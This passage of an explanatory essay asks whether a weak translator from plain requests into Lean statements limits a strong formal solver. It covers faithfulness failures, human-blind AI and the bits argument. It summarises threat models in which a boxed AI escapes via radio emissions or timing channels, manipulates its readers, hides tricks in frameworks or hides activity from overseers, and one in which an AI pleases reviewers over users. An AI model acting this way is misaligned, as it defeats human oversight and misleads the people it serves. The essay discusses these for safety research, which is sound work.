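# Whether a weak translator limits the usefulness of a strong formal solver

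## How a translator and a formal solver work together

A formal solver is a computer system that takes a problem written in a formal language, a machine-readable notation with exact rules, and returns a solution that a machine can check, such as a proof or a program. Few people write their problems in a formal language. A translator, which may be a person or an AI model, turns a request in ordinary language into a formal statement, a version of the problem precise enough for a computer to check whether a proposed answer solves it. In a split system, the translator deals with people and the solver receives only formal statements.

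Some AI safety researchers would like the solver to be human-blind, meaning that its developers build and train it without information about human psychology, wishes or society. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that people could audit such a system more independently and that it would be less likely to manipulate them. But a human-blind solver cannot work out what a vague request means, so a person or another system has to turn the request into a self-contained task.

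The best-developed examples of this division of labour come from mathematics, and most of them use Lean, a programming language and proof checker. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib, the shared library that Lean's users maintain. Anyone stating a new problem can use those definitions instead of writing their own. For decades people translated mathematics into formal language by hand, and the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years. According to Hales, autoformalization, which is machine translation from ordinary language into a formal statement or proof, became practical in 2026. In September of that year, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days.

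Hales uses the word for the translation of whole proofs from published papers. The translator in a split system has a smaller job, since it writes only the statement and the solver writes the proof. Today's mathematical solvers also aren't human-blind, since most are language models that learned from human text. They show how the two parts fit together, but not how well a human-blind solver would do.

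### One request from start to finish

Take a school problem. Two positive integers x and y satisfy 2^x · 3^y = 1296; prove that x + y = 8. The problem comes from an American contest of 2004, and the worked solution in *amc12 2004B solutions* is one line long: 1296 = 6^4 = 2^4 · 3^4, so x and y are both 4. Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, reproduce a Lean statement of it from miniF2F, a standard collection of 488 competition problems:

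```lean
theorem amc12b_2004_p3 (x y : ℕ)
    (h₀ : 2 ^ x * 3 ^ y = 1296) :
    x + y = 8 := by sorry
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces x and y as natural numbers (ℕ in Lean). The second line is the hypothesis, labeled h₀. The goal, x + y = 8, comes after the last single colon. The word "sorry" is a placeholder for the proof and lets the statement compile without one. A statement compiles when Lean can parse it, find a definition for every symbol, and confirm that each part is the kind of object the definition calls for, such as a number or a set.

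*Mathesis* is a split system with a typical pipeline. A translator model writes several candidate statements for each problem, and the Lean compiler rejects those that do not compile. A language model then breaks the original problem into premises and conclusions and rates how well each remaining candidate expresses them. The highest-scoring candidate goes to the solver.

The solver returns the same statement with a proof in place of "sorry". Many proofs would work. One starts from the fact that 2^11 and 3^7 are both larger than 1296, so x is at most 10 and y at most 6, and then tries the 77 remaining pairs, of which only x = y = 4 fits. Another compares prime factors, as the contest solution does. The person who asked doesn't need to follow either argument, because Lean checks the proof mechanically. It expands the proof into elementary steps of logic, and a small program called the kernel,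 which does nothing else, checks every step against the rules. According to Lean's documentation, a bug in the tools that find proofs therefore doesn't endanger the result, because a faulty proof fails the check, whatever produced it. Much of the appeal for safety is that people can use the work of a solver they neither understand nor trust, provided they trust the kernel.

### What the checker guarantees

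When the kernel accepts a proof, the goal follows from the hypotheses, given the definitions and axioms in use. A careful user also has Lean list the axioms behind the theorem, which exposes a "sorry" in an earlier result it relies on. If the proof comes from an untrusted source, the user can write the statement in a separate file and have a tool called comparator check that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement.

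The kernel is also software and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, a developer of Lean, recalls a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models had become very good at finding them. The remedy was to run important proofs through several independent checkers, including one by Breitner that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, went through this procedure in November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

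A formal statement is faithful when it means what the person asking meant. Proof checking cannot establish this, because the checker has no access to what the person meant, so the statement has to be certified separately from the proof. Lean's reference manual lists checks of increasing strictness, but even the strictest is useful only if the formal statement is faithful.

The school problem has a small gap of this sort. The request was for positive integers, but the Lean statement uses natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so the theorem covers extra cases. The slip is harmless here because neither x nor y can be 0. If x were 0, then 3^y would have to equal 1296, which is even. If y were 0, then 2^x would have to equal 1296, which is divisible by 3. A proof of the formal statement therefore also settles the original request.

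The same slip can make another theorem false. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. A post on the mathematics blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), contains a two-line Lean version that looks right and compiles, but again lets the variables range over all natural numbers. Setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 refutes it. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) gives in full the version that Anthropic's AI proved, which has three extra hypotheses requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0. Leaving out the word "positive" was therefore harmless in the earlier problem but makes this one false. Telling these cases apart takes some mathematics as well as care with words.

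### Where the chain can break

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, followed competition problems through a complete pipeline and distinguished three places where it can fail:

1. The translator's statement does not compile.
2. The statement compiles but means something other than the request.
3. The solver finds no proof.

A statement that does not compile is a nuisance and little more. The error shows immediately, and the translator can try again.

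An unfaithful statement that compiles is harder to catch, and it can be either too easy or too hard to prove. Yu and colleagues describe a problem that asks for a proof that a certain sequence is arithmetic, meaning that it rises by the same amount at every step. One translator model listed this property among the hypotheses, so any solver could prove the statement, but the proof would not solve the original problem. The translators they tested also sometimes wrote statements whose goal was simply "True", and a few of these passed both the compiler and the automatic comparison with the original problem.

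Other unfaithful statements are impossible to prove. In a second attempt at the same sequence problem, the sum covered the wrong range of terms. Ospanov and colleagues found 16 unprovable statements in miniF2F itself, which people had written and many research groups had used for years. One lacked a pair of parentheses. In another, every symbol in the Lean version looked right, but Mathlib defines fractional powers differently from school mathematics. In the problem, the cube root of a real number r, plus 1 divided by that cube root, equals 3, and the task is to prove that r^3 + 1/r^3 = 5778. At school the cube root of a negative number is negative, so r has to be positive. Under Mathlib's more general definition, the "cube root" of a negative number is positive, so some negative values of r satisfy the hypothesis even though the conclusion is false for them.

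When the solver finds no proof, the cause is often unclear. The problem may be too hard for it, or a mistranslation may have made the statement harder than the original or unprovable. Ospanov and colleagues therefore attribute some of the solver's apparent failures to the translator. A mistranslation can also make the statement too easy, and the solver's proof then counts as a success until someone who reads Lean compares the statement with the request.

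Such a reader is still the main safeguard. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines for people who announce results, points out that anyone can write a complicated formula and name it TheRiemannHypothesis. For a theorem that Mathlib does not already state, the guidelines require a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. An expert can usually do this quickly, but some statements take far more work. A recent Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks, according to Xena. Lean code can also correctly state and prove a result other than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not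 said that it did.

### Three meanings of "cap"

The claim that a weak translator caps what a strong solver can do could mean three different things, and evidence for one may not support the others. The simplest measure of usefulness for comparing them is the end-to-end success rate, the share of original requests for which the system returns a checked answer to a faithful statement. Suppose people send 100 requests and the translator writes faithful statements for the same 70 every time.

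A *ceiling* is the highest level of usefulness that improving the solver can achieve while the translator stays fixed. In the example, the ceiling is 70. Even a perfect solver would leave the other 30 people without an answer to the question they asked.

*Diminishing returns* means that each improvement in the solver adds less than the one before. One upgrade might bring 12 more correct answers, the next 6, and the next 3. With diminishing returns, usefulness may level off at a ceiling, or it may keep rising without limit, but more and more slowly.

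With a *constant discount*, the translator reduces every gain from a better solver by the same fraction. If a better solver would have answered 10 more requests with perfect translation, it answers 7 more with this translator, and each later upgrade of the same size also adds 7.

The example combines a ceiling with a constant discount. As long as the solver's gains fall evenly across the 100 requests, returns stay constant until the solver has answered all 70 faithful statements, and then drop to zero. The difference between a discount and a ceiling matters to a developer deciding where to spend money. Under a discount alone, work on the solver still improves results, though at a reduced rate, whereas near a ceiling it adds almost nothing and only a better translator helps.

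The solver's results must also be translated back into a form the person can use, which Ospanov and colleagues describe as the easier direction of translation. The dispute over whether a weak translator limits a strong solver's usefulness concerns the other direction, from the person's request to a formal statement.

On that path, the question is whether a stronger solver adds less and less, or eventually nothing, unless the translator also improves. One view is that translation sets the limit, because much of what people want is hard to state exactly. Kumar and Garrabrant count this among the main difficulties of their proposal, since it is not obvious how to make good use of a system that knows nothing about people. On this view, the solver soon runs short of faithful statements to work on, and extra power is wasted. The other view is that a modest translator is enough, because a short,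 well-checked statement can require an enormous amount of solving. For example, the statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and all 17 million lines of new work were on the solver's side.

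## The case that translation sets the limit

The view that translation sets the limit comes from an older debate in AI safety about how tightly people can restrict a powerful AI and still get something useful from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued the pessimistic side in Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an imaginary conversation between Alice and Bob. In that debate, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and a genie is one that carries out orders in the world. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a system of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics.

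### From an oracle to a single bit

Alice thinks an oracle is obviously safer than a genie. Bob replies that every restriction makes the system less useful, so it has to add enough safety to justify the loss. If an oracle were only 0.01% safer, he would rather have the genie. Asking the oracle to write the code for a genie doesn't help, because an oracle that can do this is no easier to build safely than the genie. Alice then adds one restriction after another, and Bob objects to each.

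| Alice's restriction | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| The AI only answers questions. | It is safe only if its builders get its goals right, and "do nothing except answer questions" is hard to formalise. |
| It sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for its answers. | It may find a way out that no human has thought of, such as the radio waves its own circuits give off. |
| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing about its hardware. | It can manipulate the people who read its answers. |
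| Nobody tells it about humans. | It may deduce a great deal from its own code. |
| It answers in a few bits. | It can pass on more information through the timing of its answer. |
| People control the timing and ask only which of two policies is better. | Its answer could steer the world toward a hostile AI. |
| It writes proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand. A verifier reads each proof, outputs 0 or 1, and then burns. | This might actually work, but it is useless. |

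The defining feature of a human-blind solver is that information about people is withheld from it. This restriction comes about halfway through the sequence, and Bob doesn't think it is enough by itself. He accepts only the last design, where people learn a single bit about a theorem they chose.

Alice suggests asking the box whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof in ZF. Bob asks how the answer would save the world. Alice says the box could take mathematics further than humans would get in two hundred years. Bob agrees that certain fields would be decades ahead, but says his own, the mathematics that MIRI worked on, would be ahead by only a week or perhaps a month. Researchers there hardly ever had an exact theorem without knowing whether it was true, and when they did, they knew within about a week. "Most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them," he says. If a group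 spends one week of the year on proofs and 51 weeks finding out what to prove, even a perfect prover can save it at most one week a year.

Alice's last idea is to let the box suggest theorems as well, which would remove the bottleneck. Bob refuses because he considers this unsafe. An AI that outlines a framework for building AI and proves something about it has many ways to hide a trick in the framework.

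The single bit of output may not be what makes the box useless, because a comment exchange on Arbital points to a way around that limit. One commenter compares the box to a SAT solver, a program that takes a logical formula with true-or-false variables and determines whether any choice of values makes the formula true. Even if the program answers only yes or no, its user can recover a complete solution by asking about one variable at a time. With the formula (a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c), the user might first ask whether there is a solution in which a is true. There is, so the user asks whether a and b can both be true. They can't, so with a true, b must be false. The user then asks whether there is a solution in which a is true, b is false and c is true. The answer is yes, which gives the full solution. A design that takes a million bits to write down would need about a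 million questions, which is slow but possible. The method works only if the AI tries its best every time. An AI that sometimes declines to answer could cause trouble by choosing when to decline.

Asking more questions never produces the formula itself, though. Someone outside the box has to write it, and Bob complains that nobody in his field could. The same complaint applies to split systems, because their solver also can't be used until someone states the problem.

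It is less clear how far Bob's argument applies elsewhere. He judges usefulness by whether the box could save the world, meaning something as decisive as protecting it from other superintelligent AIs. A box that put several fields of mathematics decades ahead would fail that test but still be very useful to people in those fields. His figure of a week or a month is an impression of one institute's work, unsupported by any measurement. The shortage he describes also arises before translation. A perfect translator would not have helped MIRI's researchers much, because most of the time they had no finished sentence to translate.

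### Kumar and Garrabrant's case for AI without human models

Bob treats ignorance of people as one weak safeguard among several, but Ramana Kumar, of the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, of MIRI, thought it deserved a research programme. In *Thoughts on Human Models* they observe that most safety research tries to teach an AI what people want from what they say, do or approve of. The result is a human model. They distinguish people's actual preferences, meaning what they would want on reflection, from the procedures they use to evaluate those preferences, such as a reviewer's yes or no. A human model captures the procedures, and an AI that optimises hard for a reviewer's yes may drift from what the reviewer wants.

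Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a mass transit system for a new city. The planners run an advanced AI on data from a made-up city, then on data from stranger made-up cities. Each time, it returns a sensible-looking network with arguments and figures in its favour. The planners then have to decide whether to trust it with the real city. If the AI knows nothing about people, a good-looking design is decent evidence of a good one. But if it has a detailed model of what people approve of, it may have found a design that suits the reviewers better than the passengers, and the planners would struggle to notice because they can check the design only with their own judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a student's score reflects knowledge of the subject if they studied the subject, but skill at passing exams if they studied past papers.

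Human-blindness reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Planners who reject a flawed design, repair the AI and try again are still selecting for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside an AI that optimises for approval directly. They also expect programming errors to do less damage in a human-blind system. If a bug reversed the sign of the AI's goal, they would rather the goal concerned puzzles than human welfare. An AI with a good psychological model of its overseers could also hide its activities from them more easily.

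The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was not convinced by the argument about audits. An audit checks whether the AI's output matches people's preferences, and an AI whose output matches them must already hold some information about people. Garrabrant later put more weight on a different reason, which he gives in a long conversation with Shah that Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (artificial general intelligence). He guesses that after 20 years of hard work people might be able to tell from an AI's internal workings whether it is thinking about physics or about humans. But he sees no hope of distinguishing an AI that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people would at least give overseers a rule they could enforce.

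Kumar and Garrabrant admit, under the heading "Usefulness", that a human-blind system lacks the information about what would be useful that a human model provides. They would let only humans working alone, or other systems that do not model humans, specify its tasks. Most split systems follow a looser rule, since their translator is usually a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Such a translator makes the solver easier to use, but it also brings back some of the risk that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid, because the translator could mislead the people who talk to it.

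They then suppose that the technical work has succeeded and that an AI can prove theorems or manufacture objects atom by atom. They still cannot say how people would get from there to a good future. Giving everyone a superintelligent tool that does not encode their values does not ensure that those values will be realised.

Kumar and Garrabrant add, under "Specification Competitiveness", that explicit specifications are fragile because people leave out things they care about. Suppose the transit system's planners ask for the network with the shortest average journey within a fixed budget. A strong solver might put every line in the dense centre and leave the outlying districts without a bus, since few journeys start there. If the planners then demand a stop within 500 metres of every home, the solver can comply with a bus that runs once a day. Each correction has to come from someone who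 knows what passengers would mind. A stronger solver doesn't reduce the number of corrections needed and may increase it, because it gets closer to the exact optimum of a slightly wrong objective. Researchers often respond to such problems by specifying less and leaving the machine to work out what people mean. Kumar and Garrabrant find it hard to see how a machine could do that without modelling people.

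The drawback of a good specification is that a solver could learn about people from it. An adequate statement of the transit problem, for example, has to contain facts about the people who will ride the system. Kumar and Garrabrant suspect that even abstract puzzles carry some information about their designers. They therefore treat human-blindness as a matter of degree in practice, although they think developers should decide early whether to aim for it.

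They do not call their arguments decisive. Two years later Garrabrant was disappointed that the essay had attracted so little attention. He thought the main reason was that neither he nor the essay offered a workable alternative to the usual approaches. The plan he sketched then, which he called unrealistic, was to have a human-blind AI work out how to turn Jupiter into a computer and then run a safe procedure on it.

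### Shah's argument from bits of information

In his reply to the essay, Shah turns its admissions about usefulness into a general limit. He starts from the space of all behaviours, or all goals, that an AI system could have. People want a very small part of that space, and information about what they want narrows the possibilities. One bit of information halves the number that remain.

Suppose a request has a million equally plausible readings. Halving a million 20 times leaves about one, so it takes about 20 bits to single out what the person meant. If the translator conveys b bits, then

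readings left = 1,000,000 / 2^b

A translator that conveys 12 bits narrows 1,000,000 possible readings to about 250 (1,000,000 / 4,096), which the solver cannot tell apart. If the solver picks one at random and solves it perfectly, it has about a 0.4% chance of solving the right one. A solver ten times as powerful has the same chance, so the translator limits the end-to-end success rate for requests of this kind to about 0.4%. One more bit from the translator would double that limit, and eight more would raise it to nearly 100%.

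The possible readings of a real request are rarely equally plausible. Shah mentions that a more formal treatment would use entropy, a measure of uncertainty that accounts for the probability of each possibility. If one reading has a probability of one half and a million others share the remaining half equally, the entropy is about 11 bits, compared with about 20 if all the readings were equally likely. Someone who always picked the most likely reading would be right half the time without further information. But identifying that reading takes ordinary knowledge about people, which a human-blind solver has only if the translator passes it on.

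The system also has to interpret the bits correctly. Shah's example is an impact measure, a rule that penalises an AI for having large effects on the world. "Other things being equal, prefer plans with small effects" is a sensible hint worth a few bits, but an AI that mistakes it for a full description of what people want will never do anything. Shah thinks the most useful AI systems will take in the most bits, interpret them correctly and behave reasonably about whatever remains uncertain.

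A formal solver is poorly suited to the last of these. It works only from the formal statement, so anything the translator left out is treated as something the person doesn't care about. A human assistant asked by the planners for the shortest average journey would guess that they also wanted some service in the suburbs, or would ask, but the formal statement gives the solver no reason to do either.

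Shah concludes that developers must choose between the dangers of human models, which Kumar and Garrabrant describe, and an artificial limit on performance in some domains. A system with a good idea of what people want understands people very well, so it has a human model, perhaps an implicit one. Without that model, it has less information to work with. He illustrates the gap with Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

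He extends the point to the approaches that Kumar and Garrabrant listed as free of human models, such as impact measures, oracles and containment. He argues that these seem not to need human models only because their supporters make claims about safety and none about usefulness. He allows that tools that work from formal specifications, the closest thing on the list to a split system, may be an exception. But he expects their usefulness to have an upper limit too, and he doubts that developers could accept that limit while competitors did not.

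### Requests that need few bits

The example of a million readings assumes that the person would accept only one of them, but often several would do. If the person would accept A out of N equally plausible readings, the translator needs to convey only about log₂(N/A) bits. If the person would accept any of 1,000 readings out of a million, that is about 10 bits, so the translator that conveys 12 is good enough, provided its bits separate acceptable readings from unacceptable ones.

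Another gap in the argument is that Shah counts information about what people want, but most of the information in a solution can be of another kind. A long proof contains millions of details that nobody knew beforehand. Hardly any of them concern people, and the solver works them out from the formal statement. The person who asked for the proof usually has no preference among valid proofs, so the translator has nothing more to convey once the statement is right. The bits argument limits how closely a result can fit a wish, but not how valuable the result can be when the wish is short to state, as with many famous theorems.

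Shah seems to agree. When Garrabrant said he wanted to know whether an AI could do superhuman scientific work without human models, Shah answered that it almost certainly could, and gave the example of DeepMind's AlphaFold. Its task can be stated in one sentence: given the sequence of a protein's building blocks, predict the protein's three-dimensional shape. Shah was much more doubtful about scientific reasoning in general. He thought that learning it from humans would be far easier than discovering it through a process like evolution, and would therefore be the best approach in most cases. His original claim was also about particular domains, which don't include AlphaFold's.

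The length of a formal statement isn't the obstacle either. Three characters of plain text can carry 20 bits, and a page can carry thousands. A poor translator leaves out necessary bits because it doesn't know what they are. A good translator can include them, which makes a split system more useful but also somewhat less human-blind, because the solver gets more information about people.

In the conversation that Bensinger published, Shah proposes a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models humans, with its place on the scale depending mainly on its task. In a comment underneath, he says that physics and engineering need little human modelling, while sales and marketing need a lot. He would like developers to steer AI toward tasks that need little. If he is right about the scale, a marketing system could be near the limit of its usefulness with a given translator, while a physics system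 with the same translator could still improve a lot. As a compromise, another commenter, annxhe, suggests an AI with unlimited ability at physical tasks but only a five-year-old's model of human social thinking. Such an AI might guess that passengers dislike waiting in the rain without being able to change its overseers' minds.

The two men also agree that training matters. Feedback on an AI's results alone can be largely independent of human psychology, but if people also judge how the AI reached those results, it can learn from their feedback a good deal about how they think. A proof checker checks only the finished proof, which suits a human-blind solver well. But Shah would be uneasy about giving up feedback on the process, since he regards it as a source of safety.

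Garrabrant accepted the limit in the bits argument and asked how much could be done within it. In the comment thread, he wrote that the line doesn't need to include all good behaviour, as long as it keeps bad behaviour out and includes enough good behaviour to get humanity through the period of greatest danger. An AI that thinks about better transistors, brain scanners or quantum computers, and never about people, might satisfy both conditions.

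Neither man had a convincing example of "enough". During audience questions, Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, said he was still stuck on this because an AI that can't interact with people seemed unable to compete or to help much with making other AI safe. Garrabrant thought it plausible that people could turn the design of a quantum computer into a series of mathematical questions, but he called this extremely hard and could not give a good account based on current physics. Shah would have bet against success, though probably not at 99% confidence. Joe Collman, another participant, objected that even after a decisive new technology, someone would still have to make AI safe.

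They were all applying Bob's standard of whether a human-blind system could save the world. A mathematics department or a chip designer would accept much less. For them, Shah's concession about physics and engineering may matter more than his general limit.

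## The case that a modest translator is enough

The opposing view is that a modest translator is enough, because a problem can take one line to state and millions of lines to solve. For such problems, the translator has a small job that it can do once and carefully, and the solver does nearly all the rest. A stronger solver can then solve more of the same translated problems without a better translator.

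### One line and 17 million

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number, s, into another. If the real part of s is greater than 1, the function's value is 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s and so on forever. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to every other complex number except 1. Its zeros, the values of s at which it equals 0, control how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians call the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on trivial, and the hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, a page of conjectures stated in Lean, gives Mathlib's version, which is shorter than 100 characters. Laid out like the school problem, with a label for each hypothesis, it becomes:

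```lean
theorem riemann_hypothesis (s : ℂ)
    (h₀ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (h₁ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))
    (h₂ : s ≠ 1) :
    s.re = 1 / 2 := by sorry
```

This means that for every complex number s, if the zeta function is 0 at s and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they added this statement and the definitions behind it to Mathlib, even though nobody knew how to prove it.

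On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two of those files contain everything Alpöge claims, and the rest contain the argument. Hardly anyone will read the argument, but a number theorist who knows Lean can read the two files.

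Checking was also quick compared with solving. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the complete proof in under 28 minutes.

The 17-million-line proof was much longer than necessary. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. An edition for human readers has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein confirmed that the short proof establishes exactly the same statements. The first proof of a theorem is often clumsy, so its length is a poor measure of difficulty, though even 76,000 lines is long for a question that can be stated in one.

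A proof can be much longer than its statement even when the statement is itself long. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and a theorem classifies them into a few infinite families and 26 exceptions. Mathlib lacks most of the exceptions, so stating the theorem in Lean requires defining them first. Xena puts the essential definitions at around 5,600 lines. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents a proof of 43.1 million lines, or more than 7,000 for each line of definitions.

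### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and OpenAI's 4,000 problems

The solver can produce an algorithm as well as a proof. 3-SAT is a restricted form of the problem that SAT solvers work on, in which each condition in the formula involves at most three variables, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". With n variables, there are 2^n combinations of true and false to try. Around 2000, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi formulated the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the number of steps any 3-SAT algorithm takes in the worst case must also grow exponentially, at least like 2^(cn) for some constant c greater than 0.

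OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked Lean proof, as Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. People had posed the question a quarter of a century earlier, and neither system needed it reworded to answer it.

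OpenAI's release of mathematics papers earlier that month extends the argument from single problems to a large batch. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and the papers report progress on 372. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One paper listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) shows how little a prompt may need to contain. It proves that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour.

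According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the papers completely solve 63% of the 372 problems and solve special cases of another 27%. Complete solutions therefore cover about 6% of the 4,000 problems. The model made no reported progress on roughly 3,600 problems that people had already stated, so the solver was the limiting factor in this run. OpenAI could give the same list to a stronger model.

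However, most of these problems were written for mathematicians, and a split system needs them in formal language. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Experts still have to compare about 150 statements with the originals, after a run in which the average solution took the equivalent of three hours. OpenAI withdrew three papers, none with Lean code, over a sign error.

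### Short questions without a computable limit

Logic gives a more general reason to expect some short statements to have very long solutions. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Suppose there were a formula that a computer could use to calculate, from a statement's length, the greatest length its shortest proof could have if it had one. The computer could then decide whether the statement was provable by checking every text up to that length. Church and Turing ruled out such an algorithm, so no such formula exists. As statements get longer, the hardest provable ones therefore need proofs whose length outgrows any limit a computer could calculate in advance.

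A translator that never writes more than a page can produce only finitely many statements. In principle a perfect solver would run out of statements to solve, so the translator does limit the solver's usefulness, but nobody can calculate how strong a solver must be to reach that limit. The argument doesn't show that these statements are worth solving. Many of the hardest one-page statements may describe the behaviour of arbitrary computer programs that nobody has any reason to run.

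### How a weak verifier can question an unlimited prover

If a solver is far stronger than its users, they also need a way to tell whether they can rely on its answers. Lean can check an answer when the solver can write out a full proof. Complexity theorists have shown that a weak verifier can check answers to harder problems if it can question the solver.

In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier can pick numbers at random, and its work must grow only moderately with the length of the claim being checked. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, but no prover can convince it of a false one except with a tiny probability.

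Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that the yes-or-no questions such an exchange can settle (IP) are exactly those a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it ran (PSPACE). His proof built on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. These questions include whether the first player can force a win in a large board game with a moderate limit on the number of moves. Trying every line of play could take longer than the age of the universe, but a weak verifier could still get the answer reliably from a prover that had it.

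The method is easiest to see in a counting problem. The formula from the SAT solver example, (a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c), has exactly two solutions. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that it has three.

1. The verifier turns the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. The verifier does the same for the other two conditions and multiplies the three expressions. Adding up this product over all eight choices of a, b and c gives the number of solutions.
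2. The verifier asks for the sum over b and c alone, which leaves an expression in a. The true answer is 1 + a − a². It equals 1 when a is 0 and 1 when a is 1, for a total of 2. To defend a total of 3, the prover has to send something else, such as 1 + 2a − a².
3. The verifier picks a random number for a, say 5. The true expression gives −19 and the prover's gives −14. The prover must now defend −14 as the value of a sum in which only b and c are left.
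4. The verifier repeats the process for b and then c. After that no variables remain, so it works out the last value itself from the formula and compares it with the prover's.

A false claim goes undetected only if one of the random numbers is a value at which the false expression and the true one agree. In this example the expressions contain no power higher than a square, so two different ones agree at no more than two values. The verifier works with remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers small. If the prime is about a million, the prover's chance of escaping detection is at most about two in a million per round, or six in a million over all three. A formula with 100 variables has more than 10^30 combinations of values to sum over, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds. Shamir extended the method from counting to questions that alternate between "for every"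 and "there is", such as questions about winning a game.

The theorem shows that a huge difference in ability does not by itself stop the weaker side from getting reliable answers, but it assumes that the question is already formal. The verifier's last step is a calculation from the formula, so if a translator has left out a condition, the verifier will accept the right number of solutions to the wrong formula. In a split system, Lean's kernel plays the verifier's role and can be weak, but whether the translator can also be weak depends on how hard the question is to state formally.

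### Reusing a statement

Work on a statement also lasts longer than most work on a single request. Loeffler and Stoll finished their formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis by 2025, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used it to judge a proof in November 2026. When the shorter proof came out days later, checkers could test it against the same statement without asking anyone what the hypothesis means.

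A formal statement can be reused after an attempt to solve it fails. If experts spend 100 hours writing and vetting a statement, and solvers attempt it 50 times, the translation work averages two hours per attempt. Each new attempt by a later, stronger solver lowers that average.

Definitions can also be reused across problems. The one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis depends on thousands of lines of earlier code. Loeffler and Stoll report about 900 lines on the theta function, from which they built the zeta function, and another 3,300 to extend a family of related functions beyond the region where their defining sums work. That code includes proofs, as well as results more general than the hypothesis required. Once it was in Mathlib, other questions about the zeta function became easy to state. A list of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics states several in a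 line or two each, including whether the function's slope is ever 0 at a zero. OpenAI's October papers include a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's zeta function. According to Leech and colleagues, this leaves little room for rigging.

Reuse therefore lets a split system improve without a better translator, because the library of vetted definitions grows. It helps most with standing questions that many people share. A one-time request about one person's circumstances benefits only from the definitions it shares with other requests.

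### Why the examples may flatter the translator

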